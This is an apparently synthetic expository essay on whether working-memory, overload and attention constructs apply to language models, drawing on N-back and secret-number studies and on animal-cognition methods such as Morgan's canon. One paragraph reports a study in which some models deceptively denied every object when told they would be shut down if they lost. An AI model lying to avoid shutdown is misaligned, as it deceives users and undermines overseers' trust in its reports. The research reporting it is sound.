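# When Human Cognitive Constructs Apply to Language Models: Working Memory, Overload and Attention Limits

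## Human cognitive constructs, language models and the animal precedent

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting the next piece of text from the text in front of them. That earlier text does not fade, so a list of letters in the input stays there, complete and in order, until the answer is finished. Yet on some psychological tests of human memory, many models do worse as the number of items to track rises, and the decline looks much like the human one. Since 2023, researchers have described such models as having a limited working memory.

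Much of the evidence comes from the N-back task, in which the subject sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, ran it on fifteen models from three families: GPT-2 (2019), Pythia (2023) and Qwen2.5 (2024). On a scale where 0 is chance, the median score fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. People also do worse as N rises, with typical accuracy of roughly 98% for 1-back, 91% for 2-back and 75% for 3-back, according to De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. The six models they tested, all from 2024 (two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families), also did worse at 3-back than at 1-back, scoring between 67% and 85% at 3-back. But the same models could repeat a list of fifty digits almost without error, whereas a typical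 person can repeat seven.

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to fifty people and nine models. On the 1-, 2- and 3-back tests combined, the people got 87% of answers right, while two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 93% and 98%. A claim about the working memory of "language models" in general is therefore too broad, because any limit applies to particular models on particular tests.

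Calling this a working memory limit needs justification, because such a limit is only one possible explanation for the observed drop in score. The model may instead have misread the instructions, or some quirk of the test may have produced the errors.

### Constructs and working memory

A construct is a psychological capacity or state that researchers infer from behaviour and do not observe directly. For example, when a person repeats seven digits correctly but stumbles over nine, a psychologist posits a capacity called working memory because it connects that result to many others and predicts new ones. Each experiment relies on assumptions about how the score reflects the hidden process, so de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) call an individual result relatively weak evidence in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, an earlier version of their study. They note that the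 result may be an artefact of the task or its materials.

To run an experiment, researchers need an operational definition, which states what behaviour will count as a sign of the construct. The choice of definition can affect the conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) illustrates with empathy. Some scientists credit an animal with empathy once they find emotional contagion, in which one animal catches another's emotional state. On other accounts of empathy, that finding would not be enough. Researchers could therefore agree on everything the animals did and still disagree about whether the animals have empathy.

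Working memory is the capacity to hold a small amount of information for a short time and use it in a task. To work out a tip, for example, you have to remember the bill while you calculate a percentage of it. Working memory therefore involves both storage and processing, and tests differ in how much they require of each. Repeating digits in order mostly requires storage. Repeating them backwards also requires reordering them, and the typical human span drops from about seven digits to about five.

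Human working memory is best known for its small capacity. A capacity limit is a bound on how much a subject can hold or process at once, and it appears as performance that falls as load rises. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at seven items, plus or minus two. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued for about four chunks, a chunk being a group of items that a person remembers as one unit, as when 1-9-4-5 becomes a single year. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because people who can group or rehearse digits will repeat more than four of them. Wang and colleagues' participants repeated an average of 6.88 digits forwards and 5.90 backwards. Psychologists have measured the limit for decades but still don't agree on why it exists.

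This disagreement matters for models because there would be little basis for comparing them with humans if human capacity were purely a matter of storage. In the usual human test, each digit disappears from the screen and the person has to remember it, whereas a model's digits remain in its input. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* argues that limits that come from storage alone should therefore largely disappear in a model, but any limit that arises while a system manipulates information could remain.

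### The N-back task and d′

Wayne Kirchner introduced the N-back task in 1958. Here is a short 2-back sequence, in which the subject compares each letter with the one two positions earlier.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | R | K | T | K | M | T |
| Letter two back | – | – | R | K | T | K |
| Correct answer | no match | no match | no match | match | no match | no match |

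The K in position 4 is a match. The T in position 6 is a lure, an item that repeats at the wrong position. The earlier T was three letters back, and the letter two back was K. A subject who answers "match" here has apparently remembered the earlier T but confused its place, since forgetting it would not produce this mistake. The subject must also update the comparison at every step, because the letter that matters for position 5 no longer matters for position 6.

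The percentage of correct answers can be a misleading score for this task. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, used sequences of 24 letters with 8 matches and 16 non-matches. A subject who ignored the letters and answered "match" at random one time in ten would still be right about 63% of the time, because most letters are non-matches. Researchers therefore prefer sensitivity (d′), which measures how well a subject tells matches from non-matches, corrected for a bias towards one answer.

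The calculation takes two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of true matches to which the subject answers "match", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-matches to which the subject gives that same answer. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve below it. Take a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. The first corresponds to about +0.99 and the second to about −0.99, so d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99) = 1.98, or about 2.0.

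We can picture each letter as giving the subject some evidence for a match, with real matches giving more on average than other letters. d′ is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The subject answers "match" whenever the evidence passes some threshold. A more cautious subject might have a hit rate of only 0.50 but a false-alarm rate of 0.023. The hit rate is much lower, but d′ is again about 2.0 because only the threshold has changed. The random guesser above has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0.

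Gong, Wan and Wang were the first to claim a human-like capacity limit for a language model. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, at N = 1, 2 and 3, with fifty sequences at each level. They decided before the comparison that a model's capacity would be the N at which d′ falls to around 1. On most versions of the letter task, that happened at N = 3, which is also where human performance typically drops. The decline was measured, but the figure of 3 depends partly on their threshold, and a stricter or looser one could have produced a different number from the same answers.

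### How a transformer reads text

GPT-3.5 and the other models above are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The puzzle depends on how a transformer processes text.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Common strings often get their own token. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, point out that a model may receive "100" as one symbol rather than three digits, which partly explains why language models have made mistakes in long sums. The context window is the tokens that the model can read when it produces the next one.

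Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers, at its position in the sequence. At first the vector describes little more than the token itself. The network is a stack of layers (between 6 and 48 in the models Gong tested), and each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result to them. By the upper layers, the vector for a letter in an N-back sequence can also carry information about the letters before it.

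The parts that bring in this earlier information are the attention heads, several to a layer. For the current position, a head computes a score for each position it can read, and then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. If $s_j$ is the score of position j, its weight is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the contents of those positions using these weights and adds the result to the running vector at the current position. Heads score positions differently, so one may put most of its weight on the preceding letter while another gives more weight to earlier copies of the current letter. Every layer also contains a block that processes each position separately.

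After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The attention weights are computed by arithmetic. They share a word with the psychological construct of selective attention, but the shared word alone is not evidence that the two are alike.

No step in this process discards an earlier letter. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to solve working memory tasks perfectly, so the general design does not rule out success. The ordinary pretrained models they examined still showed limits, but these are hard to attribute to a store running out of room.

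A distinction from memory research fits some language model errors. In 1966 Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone distinguished available information, which a person still has in memory, from accessible information, which the person can retrieve now. A name that someone recalls only after hearing its first letter was available before the cue but not accessible. *When Context Changes (2026)* applies this distinction to errors that models make after a fact in their input has changed. Because the old and new statements both stay visible in the context window, the study treats the error as competition between them. It offers this as an analogy with human memory and does not claim a shared biological mechanism.

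*Unable to Forget (2025)* examines proactive interference, in which earlier items make later ones harder to recall, in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interference and never levelled off. The study concludes that a model's resistance to this interference directly reflects its working memory capacity. One can accept the results and still doubt this conclusion, because they show how much recall declines but not what kind of process is impaired.

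### Why animal research is the precedent

Psychologists who study animals have faced this gap for more than a century. Charles Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. He collected stories that he took as signs of capacities like reason, including one about a bear that pawed at water to draw a floating object closer. But a human volunteer who has misunderstood an experiment can at least say so afterwards, while a researcher studying an animal has only its behaviour to interpret.

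Behaviour alone also doesn't show which cognitive process produced it. The primate researchers Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, write that "the exact same behavior may be underlain by very different cognitive mechanisms". Crows, for instance, drop nuts onto roads and collect the pieces. They may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may be following a habit, older than cars, of dropping nuts from a height. Watching more crows do the same thing will not settle the question. A researcher has to find a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. One test is whether the crows drop more nuts when a car is coming, after allowing for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree.

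The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof and convinced many observers that it could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner. People were unknowingly giving tiny bodily cues as the taps reached the right number, and Hans was skilled at reading them.

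Hans misled people by succeeding, but the case for a working memory limit in models rests on failure. The opposite mistake, taking poor performance as proof that an ability is missing, is therefore at least as relevant. Voudouris and colleagues describe early experiments on whether dogs can keep track of an object they cannot see. An experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. The low scores were accurate, but later work found that the container itself had distracted the dogs, and several independent tests now suggest that they do have the ability. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raise a corresponding doubt about GPT-3.5. They argue that we cannot assume that human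 memory constraints exist in a language model, or that a human test would measure them if they did.

For such cases, animal researchers developed rules and methods that do not require the subject to say anything. One is Morgan's canon, the rule against crediting behaviour to a higher psychological faculty if a lower one can explain it. Another is the search for signatures, which are patterns of error or bias that one proposed process would produce and its rivals would not.

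Unlike animals, models can talk about themselves. A chatbot asked why it missed a match may well reply that it lost track of the letters. This reply is weak evidence, because developers train models on human writing, which is full of people losing track of things and includes textbook accounts of how human memory fails. The reply could be an accurate report or just the sort of sentence that people write in that situation. The training text may also contain the psychological tests, so even a good score can come from having met the material before. Hu and Lewis add that models are often slower than people to express uncertainty, so a confused model may carry on without saying so.

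The same problem affects test scores. Wang and colleagues told their models to behave like a realistic human participant, and reminded them that humans have limited memory and make mistakes. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model from 2025, had repeated lists of twenty digits under ordinary instructions, but its average span now fell to 4.34, lower than that of the real participants. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at twenty. The digits were in Qwen's context window both times, and only the instructions changed. Someone who saw only the second score might have reported a working memory of about four items, when the test had measured the model's imitation of a forgetful person.

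The first steps in judging a claim about a model's working memory are to define the term as the claim uses it, decide which rival explanation to rule out, and check that the test was fair and that the model understood it. The next steps are to examine the pattern of errors, check whether different measures agree, and look for a simpler mechanism inside the model. The same steps apply to claims about cognitive overload or limited selective attention in models.

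## Stating what "working memory" is claimed to mean

A researcher who reports that a model has "limited working memory" may be making any of four claims. The claims differ in strength, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it says about the model | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Load | It does worse when it has more to track. | Its score stays level as the load rises. |
| Function | Something in it holds information and uses it in the task. | Its answers stay the same when researchers alter the information it supposedly holds. |
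| Signature | It makes the errors that people make, under the same conditions. | Its errors fall elsewhere. For example, lures mislead people but not the model. |
| Mechanism | Its internal operations produce the limit in the way that human ones do. | Its operations produce similar scores by another route. |

The claims get more ambitious down the table, but they are not nested. The small transformer that Xiong and colleagues trained kept track of its items and used them without error, so it satisfied the functional claim without showing a load limit. Conversely, a model that takes 3-back instructions as a request for 1-back will score worse at 3-back, even though its memory may not be the cause.

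Gong and colleagues move from the top of the table to the bottom within a few lines. They suggest, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores resemble human ones, that the model's low-level mechanisms "might be similar to human working memory, at least in some aspects". The wording is cautious, but their experiment recorded only the model's answers, so it provides almost no evidence for or against a similarity in mechanisms.

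### Competing definitions

Even the functional claim is unclear unless it specifies what counts as holding information. Gong and colleagues define working memory in a model as the ability "to selectively maintain and manipulate information for ongoing cognitive processes", which is close to the usual human definition. But a transformer drops nothing, so it can be selective only when it reads, by giving some earlier positions larger attention weights than others. Their definition leaves open whether this counts as "maintaining" a letter or just looking it up again.

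Hu and Lewis define working memory by what tasks require. Nearly any task produces partial results, and working memory is whatever keeps those results accessible for later steps. In one of their examples, a model has to complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine was...". It has to work out that the performer is John Lennon before it can get to Yoko Ono, and Lennon's name isn't in the text. If the model answers at once, it has to carry that partial result from its lower layers to its upper ones. Under this definition, any transformer that can answer such questions has some working memory, but how good it is and whether it has anything like the human limit are still open questions.

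Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) define working memory much more strictly in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They require a model to store and manipulate information without writing it out, and to keep it over several turns of a conversation. They reject N-back as a test of models because the letters stay in the context window.

The same model can do well under one of these definitions and badly under another. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) did well on 3-back when Hu and Lewis tested it, which counts as good working memory for anyone who accepts the N-back task as a measure. Huang and colleagues would not count that score as evidence, and the model failed their test.

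### Thinking of a number

In that test, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, the model replies that it has, and the user asks whether the number is, say, 4. Huang and colleagues ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers, on 17 models from 2024 and 2025.

Nobody can see which number the model has in mind, if any, but the answers have to add up in a certain way. Suppose an honest player picks number i with probability $p_i$ before hearing the question. The player says "yes" to the question about i exactly when i was the pick, so

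$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = 1$$

A preference for some numbers doesn't change the sum. If a player picks 7 in 60% of games, 7 contributes 0.6 and the other nine numbers contribute 0.4 together, so the total is still 1.

Seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two of the three GPT-4o versions, answered "no" to every number in every conversation, so their sums were 0. Four others had sums below 0.05. But the August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, 0.605 of it from the number 7, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.980.

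A sum of 0 is good evidence that the model isn't an honest player with a number in mind, but a sum near 1 is only weak evidence that it is, because a program that ignored the conversation and said "yes" one time in ten would also score 1. GPT-4o's score of 1.085 looks like luck of this sort, since the same version scored 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9, and 0.08 for 1 to 20 when Huang and colleagues changed the range.

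The equation also assumes honesty, but a player who always says "no" might be lying. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models choose an object from a short list, copied the conversation several times, and asked about a different object in each copy. They counted "no" to every object as deception. Their models had to write the chosen object in every reply, so the choice was in the transcript. Under neutral instructions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B never denied every object. When the instructions said that the model would be shut down if it lost, Gemini did so in 27% of games and Qwen in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did. So a model can deny every object even when its choice is in the transcript, but in these games that happened only when the model had an incentive to lie. Huang and colleagues gave their models no reason to lie, so their zeros are more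 likely to mean that the models had not chosen a number.

### The deduction game and the number trick

In their next experiment, Huang and colleagues asked a model to think of an object, then asked it up to 250 yes-or-no questions comparing that object with others in volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The model failed when its answers no longer fit any of the 60 objects on the researchers' list, for example because it had said its object was both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini (July 2024) failed in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o (August 2024) failed in 173 games, after 75 questions on average.

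A player who remembers the object only has to make one comparison per question, while a player without one has to find an answer that fits everything said so far, which gets harder with every turn. Huang and colleagues infer that the main bottleneck is keeping a hidden object in mind.

Their own control conditions are evidence against this. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object it had in mind, it contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games. It did so in 194 games when given the correct rankings of the objects instead, and in 145 when given both. If losing the object were the main cause of the contradictions, naming it should have removed most of them, but it removed only 15 of 173.

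Part of the explanation may be that a single error can end the game. If each answer has the same independent chance q of being a fatal error, the probability of surviving all 250 questions is $(1-q)^{250}$. GPT-4o survived 13.5% of the ordinary games, which corresponds to a q of about 0.8%, and 27.5% of the games with full information, which corresponds to about 0.5%. On this rough estimate, most of the fatal errors in the ordinary games were mistakes of comparison that GPT-4o would have made even with full information.

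The last experiment uses a magician's number trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, repeat the list so that there are eight, and then follow a series of instructions to move, insert and remove numbers. Partway through, the model sets one number aside. At the end one other number remains, and the steps guarantee that it equals the one set aside, whatever the original four were. Without written reasoning, the models seldom named two equal numbers. The best of them, Llama 3.1 405B (2024), did so in 39 of 150 attempts, while GPT-4.1 mostly replied that it hadn't been given any numbers. Models that write long reasoning before answering did far better, with 145 correct for o3-mini and all 150 for DeepSeek-R1 (both 2025).

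It is unclear what either result measures. A model can pass by answering "7" twice without following any of the steps, and 7 was the answer in 50 of o1-mini's 75 successes and 68 of o3-mini's 145. A model can also fail because it makes a mistake while following eight successive instructions, even if it did begin with four numbers. Of the three experiments, the guessing game provides the best evidence that something is missing.

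### Whether the model ever picks a number

People can only forget a number they once had in mind. If a model never computed a number, its failure to produce it is not a failure of memory and does not show that the model has a capacity limit.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) lists the places where a chat assistant could keep such a number. The trained weights are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. The transcript could hold the number, but the user would see it. The hardware also caches results computed for earlier tokens, but these depend entirely on the tokens and the weights. The only random step is the selection of the next token, so the system cannot hold a random choice that the model never writes down. A reader's reply to *There is no one there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the model's situation to waking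 with no memory of yesterday and finding a transcript in which you say that you have thought of a number.

The analogy leaves out the possibility that a model settles on a number without any randomness. The cache would allow the vectors at the words "Got it!" to encode a 7 every time the conversation opens the same way, and later positions to read that 7 through attention.

The same possibility limits a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026). In Hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by "zz", so that both "jazz" and "fuzz" fit, and the user guesses J. If the word is "jazz", the model must reveal the J, and if it is "fuzz", the model must say there is none. But if the model's only input is the public transcript, that input is the same in both cases, so the model will give each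 reply with the same probability and cannot be right in both. The model therefore cannot choose freely between the two words and still answer correctly in either case, but the proof does not rule out a model that always settles on "jazz" after that opening.

Later replies suggest that models mostly do not have such habits. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten candidates and told them to pick one in secret for a game. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked, in the copy, which candidate the model had picked. Where the software allowed it, they had the models always take the most probable token, so random sampling could not have caused any change. GPT-4o (2024) still changed its pick at least once in every game, on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and 23% when they were named things. DeepSeek-V3.1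 (2025) changed its pick on about 38% of turns with both kinds of candidate. Reasoning versions of the models changed their picks too.

Yet Luo and colleagues checked GPT-4o's visible answers for contradictions and found none. Kocakir and Ugurdag explain how this can happen. They simulated a game in which the player has to work out a five-digit number, and compared a host that fixes the number at the start with one that never has a number and only gives answers that fit all its earlier ones. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. Nobody could tell the two hosts apart from a record of their answers, so consistent play is not enough to establish the functional claim. Inconsistent play is more informative. In five games on 26 November 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode said each time that it had chosen a number, and each time it contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game,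 its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the researchers guessed that number, the reply was that only two digits were right.

Models can still hold information they have not written. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports that a simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its internal vectors, read just before the written reasoning began. On most tasks, the classifier scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers pushed the vectors along the direction the classifier had found, over half of the answers flipped. The functional claim needs this kind of intervention, because it shows that the model uses the unwritten content. But the question in these tasks determines the answer, unlike a request to think of a number, which leaves the choice open.

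Models can also represent a word they are not writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude models, including Opus 4.1 (2025), to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" while writing a given sentence, and found the word represented in some layers. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports a much weaker form of the same effect in that model. In both studies the prompt supplied the word, so the models did not have to choose one.

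A model can hold information that is absent from the text without holding it in working memory. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to hint at a secret word that appears neither in its prompts nor in its training data. The model acquired the secret in training and keeps it in every conversation, so the secret is more like long-term memory. A definition such as Huang and colleagues' therefore has to require information to be temporary as well as unwritten.

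Hidden reasoning text is a harder case. Many recent models write reasoning that the user does not see, and chat software has often deleted it after each turn. Baldelli and colleagues compared Hangman games with and without this deletion. They stopped each game after four turns, asked for the secret word in one copy of the conversation, and asked about five candidate words in others. A model passed if it confirmed its own word and no other.

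| Model (2025) | Passed, reasoning deleted | Passed, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% |

The two columns show the same models running in different software. Newer software increasingly keeps the reasoning, so the same model may pass or fail depending on a developer's settings. Baldelli and colleagues say their models lacked "private working memory". Huang and colleagues would not count a secret written in reasoning text as working memory, because the model can look it up in its context window, just as it looks up letters in the N-back task. Anyone who claims that information is "not in the visible text" therefore needs to specify whether the text is hidden only from the user or also missing from the model's input.

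In a second task, the models played a patient with a secret illness. With their reasoning kept, they passed between 16% and 82% of the time. As in Huang and colleagues' deduction game, a model can answer wrongly even when the secret is in its context.

### Whether human working memory is one thing

The mechanism claim compares models with a human mechanism, but psychologists disagree about what that mechanism is. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch divided working memory into a store for speech, a store for visual and spatial material, and a central executive that directs them. Nelson Cowan instead describes it as the currently active part of long-term memory, with a small focus of attention inside it. Gong and colleagues mention a third view, the executive attention hypothesis, according to which working memory is limited less by storage than by the ability to keep attention on the task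 despite interference.

The philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin argues that working memory is not a natural kind, meaning a category that picks out one real thing in nature, as "gold" does. His reason is that no single system in the brain does the holding and manipulating that the various theories have in common. However, people who score well on working memory tests also tend to be good at solving unfamiliar problems, which suggests that the tests measure something real. But that correlation could come from one component, such as control of attention, and researchers also disagree about how well the N-back test agrees with other memory tests. If Gomez-Lavin is right, nobody can show that a model's working memory is of the same kind as a human's, but his argument would not rule out claims about particular components.

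"Working memory" is usually claimed to mean storage (holding an item), updating (replacing an item when it stops being relevant) or control (keeping to the task and resisting distraction). People and models may well be limited in different ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a test in which the subject opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the harder picture version, and about 0.98 across the test's versions when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to 0 on the harder picture version. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have.

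The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since giving people the record nearly eliminated their errors. The evidence for the second half is weaker. GPT-5's (2025) score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues take this to mean that text makes the same information easier to reason about, but GPT-5 may instead have misread the pictures. On the text versions of the tests, the best models did as well as people or better.

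A claim is much easier to check when it names the component of working memory it concerns. "GPT-3.5 Turbo has a working memory of three" could be about updating or control, but is very unlikely to be about storage. "As N rises, GPT-3.5 Turbo more often compares the current letter with the wrong earlier one" is narrower, and a researcher can test it by asking the model to name the letter it used.

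## Deciding which explanation has to be ruled out first

Even a claim about a single component of working memory can have rival explanations. A model that does worse at 3-back than at 1-back may have trouble updating the letter it compares, or it may be following a cruder rule that fails more often as N rises. Researchers can't test every rival explanation, so they have to choose which ones to rule out before they accept the claim.

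Psychologists who study animals usually begin with the least sophisticated explanation, which they justify with Morgan's canon, a rule the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Researchers still disagree about what the rule means and whether it is a good one. With language models, it is also unclear what counts as "less sophisticated", because the system runs entirely on arithmetic.

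### Four readings of Morgan's canon

In 1894 Morgan wrote that we must never credit an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if one lower on the psychological scale can explain it. In *Morgan's Canon*, Halina (2026) describes how Morgan's dog lifted a gate latch with its head by accident and eventually learned to open the gate that way. Someone who hadn't seen the dog learn this might have concluded that it understood latches.

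Trial-and-error learning of this sort is operant conditioning, in which an action becomes more frequent because it has led to good results. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event goes with another, as when a dog salivates at a bell that has often come before food. Both are forms of associative learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animal researchers regularly have to rule out associative learning as an explanation before they can claim a more complex ability, such as reasoning about causes.

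Researchers read the canon in at least four ways, and the readings can favour opposite explanations. If chimpanzees and people behave alike on a task that people do by causal reasoning, chimpanzees might be using causal reasoning too, or they might be using a specialised form of associative learning.

| Reading of the canon | What researchers should prefer | Result for the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
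| Fewest processes | The explanation with the fewest separate cognitive processes | Associative learning alone |
| Fewest evolutionary changes | The explanation in which the fewest new traits had to evolve | Causal reasoning, inherited from an ancestor shared with humans |
| Lowest in a hierarchy | The explanation whose process ranks lowest in sophistication | Associative learning |
| Guard against anthropomorphism | No humanlike explanation until they have ruled out basic ones | No verdict yet |

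The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the evolutionary reading, oddly, favours crediting chimpanzees with causal reasoning. If humans and chimpanzees inherited it from a common ancestor, it had to evolve only once, whereas two mechanisms had to evolve if chimpanzees produce the same behaviour in a different way. The argument weakens if ordinary associative learning is enough for the task, because nearly all vertebrates already have it and chimpanzees would have needed nothing new.

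Morgan did not think the canon was about simplicity. He warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", because the simplest explanation of a dog's clever behavior is often that it thinks as we do. Later researchers nevertheless treated the canon as a rule of simplicity, and they have never agreed on how to measure simplicity. Voudouris's *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* lists nine definitions and shows that several conflict. For example, associative learning is simple if "simple" means common in the animal kingdom, but not if it means needing little experience, because associations can take a lot of exposure to form.

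In one of Voudouris's cases, two Atlantic puffins seemed to scratch themselves with sticks. A critic of the original report proposed that the birds were playing with the sticks and scratched themselves by accident. He thought this explanation was simpler because many water birds play with objects. Others thought tool use was simpler because puffins already choose and handle materials for their nests. Neither appeal to simplicity helped to establish what the puffins were doing.

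### The case against the canon

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick separates versions of the rule by strictness. Some early behaviourists took it to forbid any explanation in terms of mental states. A milder version requires researchers to accept the lowest explanation that fits the data. Another only requires them not to believe a higher explanation while a lower one fits. The mildest is a warning to students not to repeat the mistake people made with Clever Hans. Fitzpatrick thinks psychology needs none of them.

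Fitzpatrick objects mainly to the version that has researchers accept the lowest explanation that fits. If the data fit two explanations equally well, they give no reason to choose either, so it is sensible to stay neutral. People tend to credit animals with too much, but always preferring the lower explanation makes the opposite error more likely. Fitzpatrick cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued that simpler processes could account for every experiment on metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own mental states) in animals, and then concluded, at least for the time being, that animals lack it. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism" because the main evidence against metacognition was that someone had thought of an alternative.

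Carruthers also reasoned that metacognition can't be more widespread than ordinary thinking, because an animal can't think about its own thoughts unless it has thoughts. That is true, but it doesn't show whether a particular species has ordinary thinking alone or metacognition as well, since it is consistent with both. Fitzpatrick adds that the research is too young for anyone to know how rare metacognition is, and that close relatives of humans are more likely than other animals to have it.

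Researchers often call the lower explanation the "null hypothesis", which gives it a further advantage by suggesting that it wins by default when evidence is weak. In statistics, the null hypothesis is that the factor under study makes no difference, for example that crows drop nuts equally often with and without approaching cars. It has special status because the experiment is designed to let researchers calculate how surprising their data would be if it were true. The claim that an animal uses only associative learning has no such basis for special status. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argued in 2014 that sceptics therefore have to explain why the absence of a psychological capacity should be the default. In *How to Study Animal Minds* (2020), Andrews goes further and argues for dropping the canon altogether, because the ordinary methods of science already guard against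 unjustified claims.

Another objection is that people may overestimate the human performance they compare models with. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of holding animals to an inflated picture of human performance. Gilestro summarises the point in *The Mimicry Trap* by saying that people themselves rely heavily on rules of thumb and pattern matching. The habit can distort judgements about models too. For example, people score about 75% on 3-back, but anyone who expects perfection would see the same score from a model as a failure.

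### Defences, and what researchers think

Someone can accept most of these criticisms and still defend a narrower rule. Halina cites a qualified defence of associative learning by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2012). Nearly all vertebrates learn by association, and so do honeybees and cuttlefish. When researchers know that a species learns this way, they have good reason to check whether such learning explains a new behaviour before they infer anything more. This rule depends on evidence about the species, so it needs no general preference for simplicity.

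Fitzpatrick replies that the evidence for association may be weaker than it looks, because some researchers doubt that traditional associative models can explain even standard conditioning experiments. But he agrees that background knowledge can favour a lower explanation in particular cases. For example, metacognition is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's tiny brain. The two sides are closer than the title of his chapter suggests, since both would use independent evidence to choose between explanations.

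Morgan seems to have wanted something similar. In a 1903 addition, reprinted in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*, he allowed explanations in terms of higher processes if there was independent evidence that the animal had them. Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, compares the canon to a log disguised as a cannon, which destroys nothing but makes people hesitate before they advance.

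Curry also shows that Morgan's lower explanations could themselves be mental. Morgan's contemporary George Romanes believed that dogs have a general idea of "good for eating". Morgan replied that dogs need only recognise particular things as good to eat, and he accepted that this recognition was also a mental capacity.

Most philosophers have considered Morgan's own argument for the canon fatally flawed, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, maintain that it is sound. Even if they are right, the stricter rules that others later drew from Morgan's reasoning would still need their own arguments.

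In research on food-storing birds, a simpler rival explanation deserved attention. In one experiment, scrub jays hid peanuts and kibble in different places, ate their fill of one, and then searched mainly where they had hidden the other. Some researchers attribute such behaviour to mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones. Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner (2023) built two computer models of how the birds choose where to store food. One replays memories of earlier visits, while the other only adjusts the bird's preference for each place according to what it later found there.

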